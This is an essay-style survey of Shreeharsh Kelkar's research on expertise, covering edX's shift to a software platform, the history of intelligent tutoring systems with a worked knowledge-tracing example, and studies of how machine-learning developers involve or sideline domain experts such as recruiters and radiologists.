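# Shreeharsh Kelkar on machine learning, data science and professional expertise

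## Who is Shreeharsh Kelkar, and what does he mean by expertise?

Shreeharsh Kelkar is a continuing lecturer in the Interdisciplinary Studies Field at the University of California, Berkeley. He studies how software, data and artificial intelligence (AI) change work and especially expertise, meaning the knowledge and skill that others accept as authoritative on some kind of problem. His main research concerns education. He has studied the start-ups that put university courses online and written a history of computer programs that tutor students. He also writes essays for general readers on AI, data science and the place of experts in a democracy.

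Kelkar came to these subjects from engineering. According to the notes to Fabian and Kelkar's *Will EdTech change the university?*, a podcast episode of June 2025, his background was in electrical engineering and computer science, and he then did a doctorate in the anthropology of computing. His early papers fit this background. *Shreeharsh Kelkar*, an entry in a database of computer-science authors, lists seven items between 2007 and 2022. The first three concern audio conferences inside companies and collaborative tagging, in which many users label the same material. A 2013 workshop paper on two models of learning appeared at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Education, where builders of tutoring software present their work.

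Kelkar received a doctorate in history, anthropology, and science, technology and society from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2016, advised by the anthropologist Graham Jones. His thesis, *Platformizing higher education* (2016), is about the software behind massive open online courses (MOOCs), university-style courses open to very large numbers of people over the internet. Kelkar used ethnography, which involves observing people at work and talking with them over a long period. He followed programmers, instructors and researchers who took part in the MOOC start-ups' declared mission of reinventing higher education.

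Kelkar's body of academic work is small. Three articles deal with MOOCs: a 2014 piece in *American Anthropologist*, which Kelkar wrote with eight colleagues (Jones among them), and two from 2018, *Engineering a platform* in *New Media & Society* and a shorter essay on the "neutrality" of platforms in *Anthropology Now*. Kelkar's next subject was intelligent tutoring systems, programs that estimate what a student knows from the student's answers and choose hints and exercises accordingly. In January 2018, already at Berkeley, he gave a conference talk called *The Unreasonable Success of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, and he published the full history as *Between AI and Learning Science* (2022). Kelkar also has a book in progress on MOOCs, data and educational expertise. There is no sign that it has appeared, and the June 2025 podcast notes list only articles among his selected publications.

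Kelkar now writes mostly in his newsletter, *Technology and Society*. He describes its subjects as the history and future of AI, its implications for work, and the relationship between politics, expertise and democracy. Some posts comment on other scholars' papers. Two of these, *Are data scientists erasing domain experts…* and *The debate over "prospecting"*, discuss the worry that data scientists push aside domain experts, the people trained in the field where a system is used, such as teachers or recruiters.

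### The field he works in

In science and technology studies (STS), sociologists, anthropologists and historians examine how scientists and engineers work, and how institutions, money and politics shape the results. An STS researcher studying a new machine will ask who decided what it should do, whose labor keeps it running and why people came to trust it. Most people in the field reject technological determinism, the belief that technology develops on its own path and society adapts to it.

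CASTAC, a network of anthropologists of computing, has a profile page titled *Shreeharsh Kelkar* that carries the openings of several of his blog posts. In one, he asks why change looks radically uncertain when people think about the future and inevitable when they think about the past, and he suggests that students can learn something about this from watching and playing sports. In another, on how to talk about AI, he describes an STS scholar struggling to convince an engineer friend that AI owes as much to "re-arranging the world", with flexible human labor and software interfaces everywhere, as to technical invention. The friend almost always hears this as a claim that the programs are not really intelligent.

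Kelkar also disagrees at times with the technology industry's critics. One of his posts, which Culture Digitally's *Shreeharsh Kelkar* page summarizes, discusses the charge that "surveillance capitalists", the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term for companies that profit from records of what people do, are behaviorists. Kelkar answers that they are "behavioralists", who accept steering individuals as long as it makes the whole system behave in ways they think useful, and who therefore hold a different theory of freedom from the behaviorists'. He grants that the cruder label is politically useful, but asks whether it will persuade anyone once the fight over regulation gets serious. His habit of starting from engineers' own view of their work also matters for his account of expertise.

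### Skill and standing

In everyday speech, expertise is something a person has. A cardiologist can read an electrocardiogram, and most people cannot. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans defend a version of this view in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), arguing that expertise is real and that people acquire it by spending time among those who already have it. But the word also covers a person's standing. The cardiologist may prescribe drugs, a hospital pays for her opinion, and a court will listen to it. Other people grant this standing and can withdraw it, and a person can have either the skill or the standing without the other.

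The sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) is the classic account of how occupations win and lose standing. Abbott calls the tie between a profession and a kind of task a jurisdiction. Professions compete for jurisdictions in the courts and legislatures, in public opinion and in the workplace, usually at one another's expense. They compete mainly through abstract knowledge, which lets a profession redescribe a problem as one for its own members to handle. Nineteenth-century Americans, for example, took their personal troubles to the clergy. Neurologists, and later psychiatrists, redescribed many of those troubles as disorders of the nerves or the mind, and the clergy lost much of the work. A contest can also end in a compromise, where one group works under another, as nurses have under physicians, or keeps only the right to advise.

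In *STS, Meet Data Science, Once Again*, Ribes (2019) saw a turf war over data science like those Abbott described. Computer scientists, statisticians, mathematicians and information scientists all claimed the expertise and the funding, and the disciplines were arranged differently at every university Ribes looked at.

Gil Eyal, also a sociologist, shifts attention away from the professions in "For a Sociology of Expertise" (2013). He separates experts, who have recognized standing, from expertise, which is whatever it takes to get a task done. He describes expertise as a network that links people, instruments, concepts and institutions. His example is the steep rise in autism diagnoses, which he traces to the closing of institutions for children with intellectual disabilities. After they closed, parents, therapists, psychologists and special-education programs built new ways of identifying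 and treating children. This network could not have worked without the parents, even though they had no credentials.

When software enters a field, a researcher following Abbott would ask which group has taken over the task, while one following Eyal would ask what combination of people and machines now performs it. That combination may include people who have lost their standing. For example, a teacher could have no say over the design of an online course that would still be useless without her knowledge.

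Kelkar adds "tool-making" to this vocabulary, presenting it in the thesis as a new form of expertise. Tool-makers see themselves as building software whose users determine its ultimate purpose. They draw on other kinds of expert knowledge as they build, choosing for themselves which kinds to use. Kelkar argues that this allowed computer scientists in the MOOC world to intervene in education while presenting themselves as neutral builders of systems for someone else's field.

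Tool-making in this sense requires programming skill and the standing to decide whose knowledge of teaching goes into the software. Oddly, that standing rests on the tool-makers saying that the problem belongs to the user, whereas Abbott's professions claim problems as their own. This makes the tool-makers' authority harder to contest, since a teacher who objects can always be told that she is free to use the tool as she likes. Kelkar holds that open-ended software of this kind is spreading through many industries and bringing the norms of Silicon Valley with it. His fieldwork covers only MOOCs, so the broader claim is more of a proposal than a finding.

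### Drawing lines and making measures

Much of the competition for standing is argument over what counts as part of a field, and therefore over who may speak for it. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn named this boundary work in 1983. His best-known example is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science in two nearly opposite ways, depending on his rival. Tyndall stressed that science was practical and rested on observation when he argued against the clergy, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he argued against engineers and mechanics.

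Ribes applies Gieryn's idea to the line between "the social" and "the technical", which he treats as negotiated rather than natural. He also describes an ambition peculiar to data science, whose supporters present it as a universal science that every other science will need. They call the fields they bring it to "domains". In their view, a biologist or a historian has a domain, and a data scientist has methods that work in all of them. Gieryn's idea also fits a remark in the title of Kelkar's post about MOOC platforms, "We do software so that you can do education". The remark sounds modest, but it places everything that counts as software outside the educator's reach.

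Commensuration also shifts authority, but less visibly. In a 1998 article, Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens described it as turning different qualities into a common measure so that people can compare them. A teacher who gives an essay 72 out of 100 combines its argument, evidence and style into one number, and someone who has never read the essay can then rank it against a thousand others. For some purposes, such comparisons are fairer than a reader's impressions. But scoring also gives some authority to whoever designs the scale, and people tend to overlook whatever the scale leaves out.

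### Why machine learning seems to make experts dispensable

Engineers build an expert system, an older kind of AI program, by writing down a specialist's knowledge as facts and logical rules. A machine-learning program instead adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Since the examples seem to contain the knowledge already, engineers no longer seem to need a specialist to explain the rules.

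*Engaging the ethics of data science in practice*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, says that STS scholars in the 1990s harshly criticized the older approach and reported that expert systems routinely failed. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* notes that such systems worked only in the narrowest applications, and that developers largely dropped them for deep learning, a more effective form of machine learning.

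*Who and What Drives Algorithm Development*, an ethnography of an AI start-up, recounts a meeting about software to detect nodules in medical images. An engineer, Tim, told the team that radiologists "have diagnostics in their head" and that the company could get the same diagnostics from the images. The chief executive planned to hire radiologists to annotate images and then build the product from these examples. Tim doubted that the company would know what to do with full-time radiologists and thought consultants would be best. The ethnographer describes the radiologists' knowledge as a kind of fuel for the algorithm. Eyal would count these radiologists as part of the expertise in the finished product, even though they had little say over it.

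The start-up is only one case, but a review of the research literature is consistent with it. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024) found that machine-learning papers often use the word "expert" without defining it. Researchers seldom looked for knowledge outside formal education and professional certification, and they tended to use experts as a source of textbook knowledge, for instance by having them label data. They thus treated credentials, which are a sign of standing, as the test of skill, and didn't use much of what experienced practitioners know beyond the textbook.

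Researchers dispute whether this amounts to displacement. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman reject the common view that machine learning and domain expertise are opposed. The developers they studied alternated between excluding domain expertise from their system and including it.

### Experts and democracy

If expertise is partly a status that others grant, then who should grant it is a political question. In an August 2025 newsletter essay, Kelkar argued that consulting ordinary people instead of experts, a popular proposal, does not by itself make a decision more democratic, and that its advocates should set out the value tradeoffs.

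The view under challenge has serious defenders. The Loop's *A case for technical democracy* argues that the people in charge of complex technologies such as AI tend to remove these technologies from public debate. It proposes that experts should no longer have automatic legitimacy and that previously unheard voices should be included. The political economist Jonathan Bendor takes a more moderate position. Harrison (2024) reports in *Why the Experts Should Answer to the Amateurs* that Bendor respects specialized knowledge but points out that experts are amateurs at most things. He wants experts to be accountable to non-experts, which would leave experts in their jobs with laypeople overseeing them.

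Kelkar's negative claim looks right. An elected school board that has to choose a tutoring program might hand the decision to thirty parents it selects. The other parents would not have picked those thirty and could not remove them, though they could vote out the board. If the program that teaches best also keeps the most detailed records on each child, somebody still has to weigh learning against privacy, even if parents replace the teachers on the committee.

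The demand to set out tradeoffs is more open to objection. A supporter of technical democracy could reply that experts usually draw up the list of tradeoffs, and that the concerns of people who aren't present never get onto it. That is a good reason to include those people while the list can still change, but a weaker reason to think that their presence settles how the board should choose.

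## How did computer scientists gain authority over online education?

In 2011 Sebastian Thrun, a Google engineer who also taught at Stanford, opened his computer science class to anyone online. About 160,000 students signed up (van Dijck and Poell 2015), and a month after the course ended Thrun had raised enough venture capital to start Udacity. Coursera, another Stanford venture, followed within months, and in May 2012 Harvard and MIT announced edX, a non-profit. The *New York Times* called 2012 "the year of the MOOC", according to Zócalo Public Square's *So What Exactly Happened to the MOOC?* (2022). Early proponents claimed that MOOCs would improve teaching on campus and bring good education to a vast global population. Flamenbaum, Buyandelger and colleagues, including Kelkar, recalled in *Anthropology in and of MOOCs* (2014) that MOOCs arrived so suddenly that many academics did not know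 what to make of them.

Kelkar followed edX from 2013 to 2015. His thesis centers on the people who made and studied the courses, not on the students, so it provides evidence about who decided how the courses would work but little about how much anyone learned. It also covers a single non-profit, while Udacity and Coursera had investors to satisfy. Kelkar summarizes his findings in *We do software so that you can do education*, a Culture Digitally post based on the article *Engineering a platform*.

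### How edX became a software organization

edX's first employees thought of it as an educational institution. It had two main divisions: the engineers, who wrote the software, and the Fellows, who worked between the engineers and the instructors at partner universities. Early advertisements for the Fellow's job asked for a doctorate in some discipline and an interest in "innovative pedagogies", and the management wanted Fellows from every part of the university, humanities included. A Fellow with a doctorate in physics would know the physics and the software, and would have ideas about how to teach one through the other. Robin, one of the Fellows, described his job to Kelkar as that of a "learning engineer", because it lay between teaching and software and also between academic and corporate life.

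But edX had to support itself. It hoped that some learners would pay a small fee for a "verified certificate", and it could expect more of them if it offered more courses. In 2012 it had 3 partners and 7 courses. About five years later it had more than 90 partners and more than 600 courses, far too many for Fellows to help build each one.

Kelkar insists that this was a choice. edX could instead have made a few highly innovative courses with selected partners and licensed them for money. But he writes only that this seemed unsuitable "for various reasons". If one reason was that universities would not have paid for licensed courses, then the need for income, more than the engineers' ideas about software, explains most of what followed.

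To make so many courses possible, edX built an interface called Studio, which let instructors put a course together without writing code or having a Fellow help them. Much like the blogging software WordPress, Studio handled the course's appearance while the instructor supplied the educational content. edX asked its partner universities to provide any further help their instructors needed. Instructors had been collaborators with some claim on the engineers' attention, but now they became users. Kelkar compares them to people who post videos on YouTube and developers who write iPhone apps, who can be as inventive as they like but can't change YouTube or the iPhone itself.

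The Fellows became "program managers" or "relationship managers". They used documentation, seminars and phone meetings to help partners with technical questions and best practices, but did not advise them on teaching. Job advertisements no longer mentioned pedagogy. Many of the original Fellows left, some for partner universities where they could keep working on teaching, and the newer managers often came from business consulting.

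Robin's phrase "learning engineer" lasted longer at the universities. Instructional teams at MIT often thought of themselves as learning engineers, and MIT's policy report *Online Education* recommended supporting the new profession. Joshua Kim, who headed Dartmouth's center for teaching and learning, replied that he had never heard the title and that his school called these people instructional designers. Kelkar thinks the difference goes beyond the name, because MIT's definition of a learning engineer emphasizes skill with software tools and so remodels the teacher on a Silicon Valley worker. Rich universities now had people who combined teaching with software, but the power to alter the software stayed at edX, which had abolished the job that required both.

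The managers who replaced the Fellows still had to talk to users a lot. Shestakofsky and Kelkar (2020), in *Making platforms work*, call this "relationship labor", the human work by which a platform company tries to win its users' consent. Companies tend to leave it out when they describe what they do, and scholars had largely neglected it too. Shestakofsky had studied a start-up that ran an online market for local services, and the two found that managers there, as at edX, dealt personally with users' concerns. A platform that only gave people tools and left them alone would have needed far fewer of these managers.

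### Who decides what the software does

One edX employee described the division of labor as "We do software so that you can do education." Harvard and MIT, edX's first clients and patrons, came to doubt that the division was so clear. As the number of partners grew, they had less and less say over the software. In the Culture Digitally post, Kelkar reports their argument that the software had a theory of teaching built into it and that they, as the experts on teaching, should have more influence over its design.

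An instructor builds an edX course in Studio out of videos, text, exercises and discussion threads. The software can instantly mark numerical or multiple-choice answers for any number of students, so it works well for a course on electronic circuits but badly for a seminar in which students learn by arguing over a poem. Nobody at edX has to forbid such seminars, because instructors will notice that courses like the one on circuits are much easier to build.

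edX's architects granted that the software embodied some pedagogy and still claimed the final say over which features to build. They understood the software best, they said, and they were also best placed to see what would benefit the whole "eco-system" and not just particular partners. Understanding the software is a matter of skill. Seeing the whole system is a matter of sitting at its center, and the architects had put themselves there by turning their partners into users. Still, the argument has some force. Ninety partners will ask for different things and someone has to choose among them. If Harvard and MIT had done the choosing, the software might have come to suit universities with large support staffs. Kelkar himself noticed that instructors who were formally equal on the platform got very unequal help from their home institutions.

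Professors at poorer universities had a different complaint. In 2013 the philosophy department at San José State University refused to teach with an edX course by the Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel, and explained why in an open letter that Fabian and Kelkar list in their podcast notes. The department saw Harvard and edX as one party, and feared that students at wealthy universities would have their own professors while everyone else watched videos.

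Kelkar's thesis chapter on tool-makers, which covers the computer scientists, argues that at edX the software came first and the teaching had to take shape within it. This reverses the usual understanding of educational technology, in which programmers implement what experts on teaching ask for. Kelkar calls such software "software-as-platform". Its makers revise it quickly and often, using data to decide what to change. They want it to serve any number of people while adapting to each one.

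Computer scientists can believably claim to be neutral because they let users decide what the software is for. A computer scientist who wrote a course on the French Revolution would have to answer to historians, but one who builds a tool for making courses can take an idea about memory from psychologists and an idea about exams from professors, and leave aside whatever else they recommend. Kelkar returned to the subject in "From Programming to Platform Expertise", a chapter on technical reformers and the reinvention of institutions in Yost and Con Díaz's *Just Code* (2025), a collection on computing, power and inequality.

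### Why the universities went along

Harvard and MIT had already committed themselves to online education when Kelkar began his fieldwork. The sociologist Gebre-Medhin (2018) examines why in *Reengineering Elite Universities*, drawing on 45 interviews with leaders at Stanford, MIT and Harvard. He found that professors moved first at Stanford. Thrun wanted to know whether there was a huge unmet demand for training in machine learning, and whether outsiders could do as well as Stanford undergraduates. Administrators had not expected this and responded by creating a for-profit spin-off. MIT and Harvard declined to make profit a central consideration. In Gebre-Medhin's view, the universities were competing for leadership in academic computer science, and this competition was eroding the distinction between arts-and-science universities and schools of applied science.

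He also points out that the universities made these investments before there was any consensus that MOOCs taught well or saved money. He and Kelkar agree that computer scientists gained their authority over online teaching without first having to show results, and neither thinks the technology made the outcome inevitable.

The two accounts seem to disagree about money, which Kelkar considers the reason edX became a platform. Both may be right about different moments, since a university can turn down profit and still not want to pay a non-profit's bills forever. University leaders also have some reason to play down revenue when a sociologist asks about their motives. Still, the contrast with Stanford, which was willing to back a company, suggests the difference was real.

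Gebre-Medhin and Kelkar also look for the contest in different places. Gebre-Medhin's interviewees worried about their universities' position among other universities. Kelkar observed the organization that two of those universities, Harvard and MIT, had set up, and saw its staff take over decisions that the universities believed were partly theirs. An interview study of university leaders could easily miss this, because it happened through job descriptions and lists of software features.

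### What very large courses could show about learning

An online course can record every click, whereas a lecture hall leaves few records. Gebre-Medhin describes how course operators can find out whether a student works at night, how long she spends on a page, and whether she starts studying days or only hours before the final exam. Enthusiasts expected that more students would bring more data, and that more data would help tailor teaching better. This gave computer scientists something to offer in the study of learning, where the established experts were in schools of education.

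Kelkar found that edX encouraged instructors and researchers to run A/B tests, in which the software randomly shows each student one of two versions of something and records which version does better. With tens of thousands of students, even a small difference will show up. But someone first has to choose a common measure of "better", such as the score on the next quiz, and a quiz taken ten minutes later can't show whether students will still understand the idea in a year.

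The best-known early studies came from a joint team led by Andrew Ho, an education researcher at Harvard, and Isaac Chuang, a professor of physics and of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT. Their data covered 68 courses, 1.7 million participants and 1.1 billion logged events, according to eCampus News' *Harvard, MIT combine research efforts to uncover new MOOC trends* (2015). But the team needed a survey to learn something the logs would not have shown, which was that as many as 39 percent of learners, in some cases, were teachers. Chuang told the Harvard Gazette (2015) that this finding "jumped out" for him.

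Researchers who studied the courses' participants came to doubt the promise of education for everyone. They too used data from 68 Harvard and MIT courses. In Education Week (2015), they reported that American participants tended to live in richer and better-educated neighborhoods than the average resident, and that among those who registered, the better-off were more likely to earn a certificate. The gaps were wider for adolescents and young adults, who are at the age when people usually enter science and engineering.

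Others thought MOOC builders knew too little about existing research on learning. *Two Revolutions in Learning* (2013), an editorial in *Science*, described that research as a parallel revolution, often unconnected with MOOCs, and called for applying it to online courses. Justin Reich, an education researcher who had worked on Harvard's MOOCs, complained in the same journal in 2015 that his colleagues had terabytes of data on clicks but little idea what had changed in students' heads. He wanted courses to test students' knowledge before and after, and researchers to run more experiments.

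Kelkar took a more conciliatory line in his 2013 workshop paper, *Two Models of Learning*. He wrote that computational learning scientists treat learning as taking in particular propositions, and teaching as arranging those propositions to suit the learner's capacities. Cultural anthropologists, he wrote, treat learning as becoming a member of a community. They see school as one such community, with its own style of learning, and hold that how well students pick up this style depends on their social and cultural resources.

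A researcher with the computational view would look for the paths through a course that lead students to grasp a concept, while an anthropologist would read the discussion forum to see how students make sense of the material with one another and with the teacher. Kelkar thought the anthropologists' view might be more useful for humanities courses, where assignments are mostly essays or dialogue, but he did not call either view wrong.

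He even suggested where programmers might look for ways to build it into software. AI researchers had once argued over whether thinking consists in manipulating symbols by rules or in responding to one's surroundings as one acts, a view known as situated action. Supporters of situated action wrote their own programs, including one by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a video game by reacting to whatever was near its character, without planning ahead. Kelkar proposed that such approaches could serve as examples for a computational model of learning as socialization. The paper is only a page long and the proposal is a sketch, but it makes his work harder to read as a complaint against computer scientists, since he found the alternative in their own history.

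### What became of MOOCs

EdSurge (2017) reported that 280 online courses from Harvard and MIT had drawn 2.4 million people in four years and issued roughly 245,000 certificates, about one for every ten participants. That ratio makes the courses look worse than they were, because many of the other participants may never have meant to finish. Of those who answered a survey, 32 percent were or had been teachers, and a teacher who only wants to see how a colleague explains a theorem doesn't need a certificate. Still, the excitement had passed, and in 2018 Gebre-Medhin titled part of his conclusion "MOOCs: Back to the Margins".

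The pandemic then brought a second wave of users. Coursera added 31 million in 2020, up from 8 million the year before, and edX added 10 million, twice as many as in 2019, according to the podcast Soonish. Reich remained skeptical. Looking back on "MOOC mania," he told Stanford Digital Education that anyone who had lived through such crazes could watch schools spend precious resources on technology that did not help most students.

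Universities have kept their students, and MOOCs still draw millions of people, many of whom would never have enrolled at Harvard or MIT. In June 2025 Fabian and Kelkar were still discussing whether MOOCs would displace the traditional university or had only been a fad, but neither description fits very well.

edX itself did not stay with its founders. In 2021 Harvard and MIT sold it for $800 million to 2U, a for-profit company that runs online programs for universities. The two universities had already lost much of their say over the software during Kelkar's fieldwork, and now they gave up the organization as well. 2U filed for bankruptcy in 2024, and its creditors took it over, edX included.

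## Do system-builders displace domain experts?

At edX, engineers turned professors into users of software that the professors could not change. In Kelkar's other historical case, by contrast, the computer scientists who set out to imitate a human tutor with intelligent tutoring systems had to give teachers a good deal of authority before schools would use the systems.

### How tutoring programs got into schools

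The first intelligent tutoring program, SCHOLAR (1970), discussed the geography of South America with students through typed questions and answers. In *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (1997), Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson trace the idea of such tutors mainly to AI researchers rather than education specialists, and they think the field suffered as a result. In developing SCHOLAR's successors, researchers turned to how programs could understand language and away from how to use them well. Researchers judged programs by how much student behavior the programs could interpret. At the field's two most recent conferences when the paper was written, only about one paper in forty compared a program with another way of teaching.

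Money for AI research came in booms and busts. Kelkar argues that the tutoring researchers got through them by taking on new professional identities, above all "learning scientist", while keeping their AI credentials. Learning scientists claimed that their expertise in learning and cognition was separate from knowledge of the subject or of technology, and more important than either. This boundary work had some substance, since the group at Carnegie Mellon University worked from John Anderson's psychological theory of how people acquire skills. It also attracted funding. In 2005 the National Science Foundation awarded $50 million over ten years for a center in Pittsburgh that, in Kelkar's account, has sustained three research communities, including the learning sciences.

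To get a program into classrooms, Kelkar writes, the builders had to hand substantial authority to teachers and rethink the program as an aid for teachers and students working together. Ken Koedinger, who led the work in Pittsburgh's schools, had learned how hard it was to fit an earlier geometry tutor into an existing textbook course. For algebra, his team started from a new curriculum that local mathematics educators were writing. These educators wanted algebra taught to all students, with realistic problems. In one exercise, a student compares the prices of two car-rental agencies by filling in a spreadsheet, writing the equations and graphing them. The team came to recommend two days a week with the software and three in an ordinary classroom.

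In Koedinger and Aleven (2015), *An Interview Reflection on "Intelligent Tutoring Goes to School"*, Koedinger recalled no change of mind, saying that the team had "always" seen its tutors as part of a teacher's toolkit and never as a substitute. He may be right about his own team, while Kelkar's history goes back to the 1960s. But the 1997 chapter Koedinger co-wrote says that the field's founders took the human tutor as their model, and a team whose work led to a company selling software to schools has reason to stress its respect for teachers. Kelkar's version seems more likely for the field as a whole.

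### How a program turns answers into a number

Teachers gained authority over the course, but the builders kept control of the theory of learning built into the software. The Carnegie Mellon tutors divide a skill into small rules, such as dividing both sides by a to solve aX = b for X. The program compares each step a student takes with the steps its rules would produce and updates its estimate of the probability that the student knows each rule.

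Corbett and Anderson's method for doing this is Bayesian knowledge tracing. It needs four numbers for each rule, which, as *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* points out, someone must supply from outside the model:

- the probability that the student knows the rule at the start
- the probability of a slip, meaning a wrong answer from a student who knows the rule
- the probability of a lucky guess from a student who doesn't
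- the probability that a student who doesn't know the rule learns it at any one step

Here is an illustration with made-up values. Let the starting probability be 0.4, the slip 0.1, the guess 0.2 and the learning rate 0.1. The student answers correctly. She might have known the rule and not slipped (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36), or not known it and guessed (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12). The probability that she knew it is therefore

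0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

The program then allows for the chance that she learned the rule just now:

0.75 + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.775

Two more correct answers would bring the estimate to about 0.99. If her first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have fallen to about 0.17. The program keeps giving her problems until the estimate for every rule in the section is close to 1, and then it moves her on, an approach educators call mastery learning.

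Her teacher may know that a friend told her the answer, or that she can divide both sides by *a* but doesn't know why that works. The teacher can also tell from a wrong answer whether the student mistyped a digit or subtracted when she should have divided. The Carnegie Mellon tutors did not try to diagnose misconceptions, so both mistakes would lower the estimate by the same amount. But no teacher could keep a separate estimate for every rule and every student in a class of thirty and revise it at each step.

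### What happened when schools used the software

The first large study, in 1993–94, covered 470 students in three Pittsburgh schools. They did 15 percent better than comparison classes on standardized tests and 100 percent better on tests of what the new course was meant to teach. Koedinger later conceded that the paper had "more of a marketing character" than a senior scientist would have given it. The researchers had not assigned students at random, and they could not separate the effect of the software from that of the new curriculum. Even so, 75 schools were using the program by 1998–99, and about 3,000 by 2015.

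RAND, a research organization, later ran a much stronger test. The trial covered 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states, with about 25,500 students (Israni, Sales and Pane 2018, *Mastery Learning in Practice*). The researchers matched similar schools and then randomly assigned each one to the Cognitive Tutor algebra course or to the algebra course it already used. Each school took part for two years, with a new group of students in the second.

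In the first year, the two groups' exam scores did not differ significantly, according to IES's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a summary from the federal institute that funded the trial. In the second year, high schools with the tutor scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant. Another federal review, What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), found no fault with the design of the high-school study but listed neither year's result as significant, so the gain is less certain than the summary suggests.

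The trial also tested a whole course, with its own textbooks, four days of training for teachers and a recommended three days a week of ordinary lessons. It is therefore evidence about software that assists a teacher, and can't show what would happen if a school replaced teachers with the software.

Teachers did use the authority they had. They could move a student to a new section regardless of what the software estimated, and schools could ask for a different order of topics. Israni and colleagues examined the software's logs for 4,460 students in 18 of the high schools. In the second year, the median student spent about 24 hours on the software, down from 33, and schools in Texas switched almost entirely to customized versions. The benefit appeared in that year, even though students moved on without showing mastery much more often.

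The same analysis found that moving students on early probably lowered their scores, though the effect varied a lot between classrooms, so we can't conclude that the teachers had learned when to ignore the program. Some teachers seem to have moved students on to help stragglers catch up with the class, and others to cover topics before a state exam. A teacher preparing for a state exam might lower her students' scores on the researchers' test by a few points and still be doing what her school wanted. The software could not take this into account, because its estimates concern only the rules of algebra.

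### Recruiters and a hiring algorithm

Unlike the tutoring researchers, who stayed in one field for decades, data scientists move between domains. In *The debate over "prospecting"*, Kelkar asks whether domain experts lose power when data scientists do what Slota and colleagues call "prospecting" in their fields. In another post, *Are data scientists erasing domain experts…*, he answers no, based on one paper, and adds that the full answer depends on what you mean by "domain experts" and "erasing".

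For the paper, Elmira van den Broek, Anastasia Sergeeva and Marleen Huysman spent two years studying developers who were building a machine-learning system to help a large international organization hire people. The developers wanted to get domain experts "out the loop" and use the data to identify who would do well. But they also needed a system that made sense to the people who did the hiring. Working closely with the technology led the developers and the experts to reflect on how they made their judgments, so the developers kept changing their minds about how much of the experts' knowledge to include. The two groups ended up with a hybrid practice that combined machine learning with the experts' knowledge.

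*Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019), an earlier paper probably about the same project, describes such a hybrid in more detail. It draws on 726 hours of observing graduate recruitment at a consumer-goods company with the pseudonym MultiCo, where more than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 jobs. The human resources (HR) team asked 40 top-performing employees to play computer games that measured traits such as assertiveness. An algorithm then gave each applicant a percentage for how closely their traits matched those of the top performers. HR had chosen the top performers by their appraisal scores. Appraisals are usually managers' opinions, so the data behind the algorithm probably included the experts' judgment from the start.

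A pilot seemed to show that the company's assessors were biased, because they tended to pick extraverts while the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. HR managers brought this up at every final panel. But the vendor's product assessed more than 150 traits, and with data on only 40 top performers, a few differences would appear by chance.

HR kept people involved in every step. Its staff looked at the score but selected applicants themselves, and did not let the software reject anyone automatically. They thought the automated rating of video interviews was unreliable, so they scored the videos by hand. Junior managers ran the next round, and senior managers made the final decision. Later the HR team departed from its own fixed cutoff score, managers overruled the software's assessments, and the data scientists complained that people were using the system incorrectly.

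The case supports Kelkar's view that system-builders do not displace domain experts, but it also shows why he qualified it. In *Hiring algorithms*, a later chapter on an AI hiring tool, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2024) found that HR professionals welcomed the tool as an opportunity and used it to reshape their own roles. If the domain experts are the recruiters, they did fairly well. If they are the managers who will work with the new trainees, the software gave HR a number it could use to challenge their judgment. The managers still made the final decision, but only on the few applicants who reached that stage.

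"Erasing" is also ambiguous. Nobody at MultiCo seems to have lost a job or a formal right to decide, but work can change a great deal even when people keep both. In *Artificial Intelligence at Work*, a thesis based on three years with a vendor of hiring software and its main client, Van den Broek (2022) found that the technology standardized how people worked. A recruiter who used to read applications and now checks percentages still has her standing, but she may get less practice at the skill behind it.

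### When experts only supply data

Other studies are much less encouraging. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, interviewed 68 developers who were building AI for places with few resources. The developers relied on domain experts such as farmers and radiologists, but treated them as little more than data collectors with standardized tasks to repeat. When the data was poor, the developers blamed the experts, calling them lazy, corrupt or non-compliant.

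The evidence comes from interviews with developers, so it shows their attitudes, and a farmer might explain the same bad data differently. He might have left a field on a form blank because the question made no sense for his crop. A developer who thinks of him as a data collector won't ask why, and so won't learn what would have improved the form.

*What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith's review of 112 machine-learning publications, suggests that this narrow use of experts is common. Experts supplied data for training or testing in 37 instances and served as informants in 32, but in only 4 did they help decide what a system should predict and how people should use it. The Pittsburgh educators, whose curriculum came before the algebra tutor, would have been a rare exception.

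In their review, however, Díaz and Smith searched titles for words such as "domain expert" and could count only what the publications reported. Technical papers normally describe the finished system, so they could easily leave out the back-and-forth that van den Broek and colleagues saw over two years. The real number of experts who influenced a system's purpose is therefore probably higher than 4, though it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

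Bargaining power may explain much of the difference between these cases. Pittsburgh's schools could have refused the tutor, and MultiCo's HR team had commissioned the hiring software. A farmer who records data for a distant developer has neither kind of leverage. If so, the hiring study is a favorable case for Kelkar's claim that system-builders don't displace domain experts, and the claim applies best to experts whose support the system-builders need.

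### Two projects at one fashion company

But experts who have the power to refuse may still not shape a system. Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, in *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, spent four years following AI developers at a multinational fashion company. The developers needed to learn from people such as store managers and the staff who allocate supplies, but had no authority over them. The same developers drew out the experts' knowledge on one project and failed to on another, so their skill can't easily explain the difference.

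Narayanan and colleagues point to how the company had organized the work. The developers did better when it was clear whose job a task was, the task was central to that job, and different people did it in much the same way. Suppose a developer wants to automate decisions about which coats to mark down. If one office makes those decisions all day by a shared method, the developer knows whom to ask and can learn a lot from a few conversations. If two hundred store managers each make them in a spare half hour, no one can speak for the rest, and few will want to spend an afternoon explaining.

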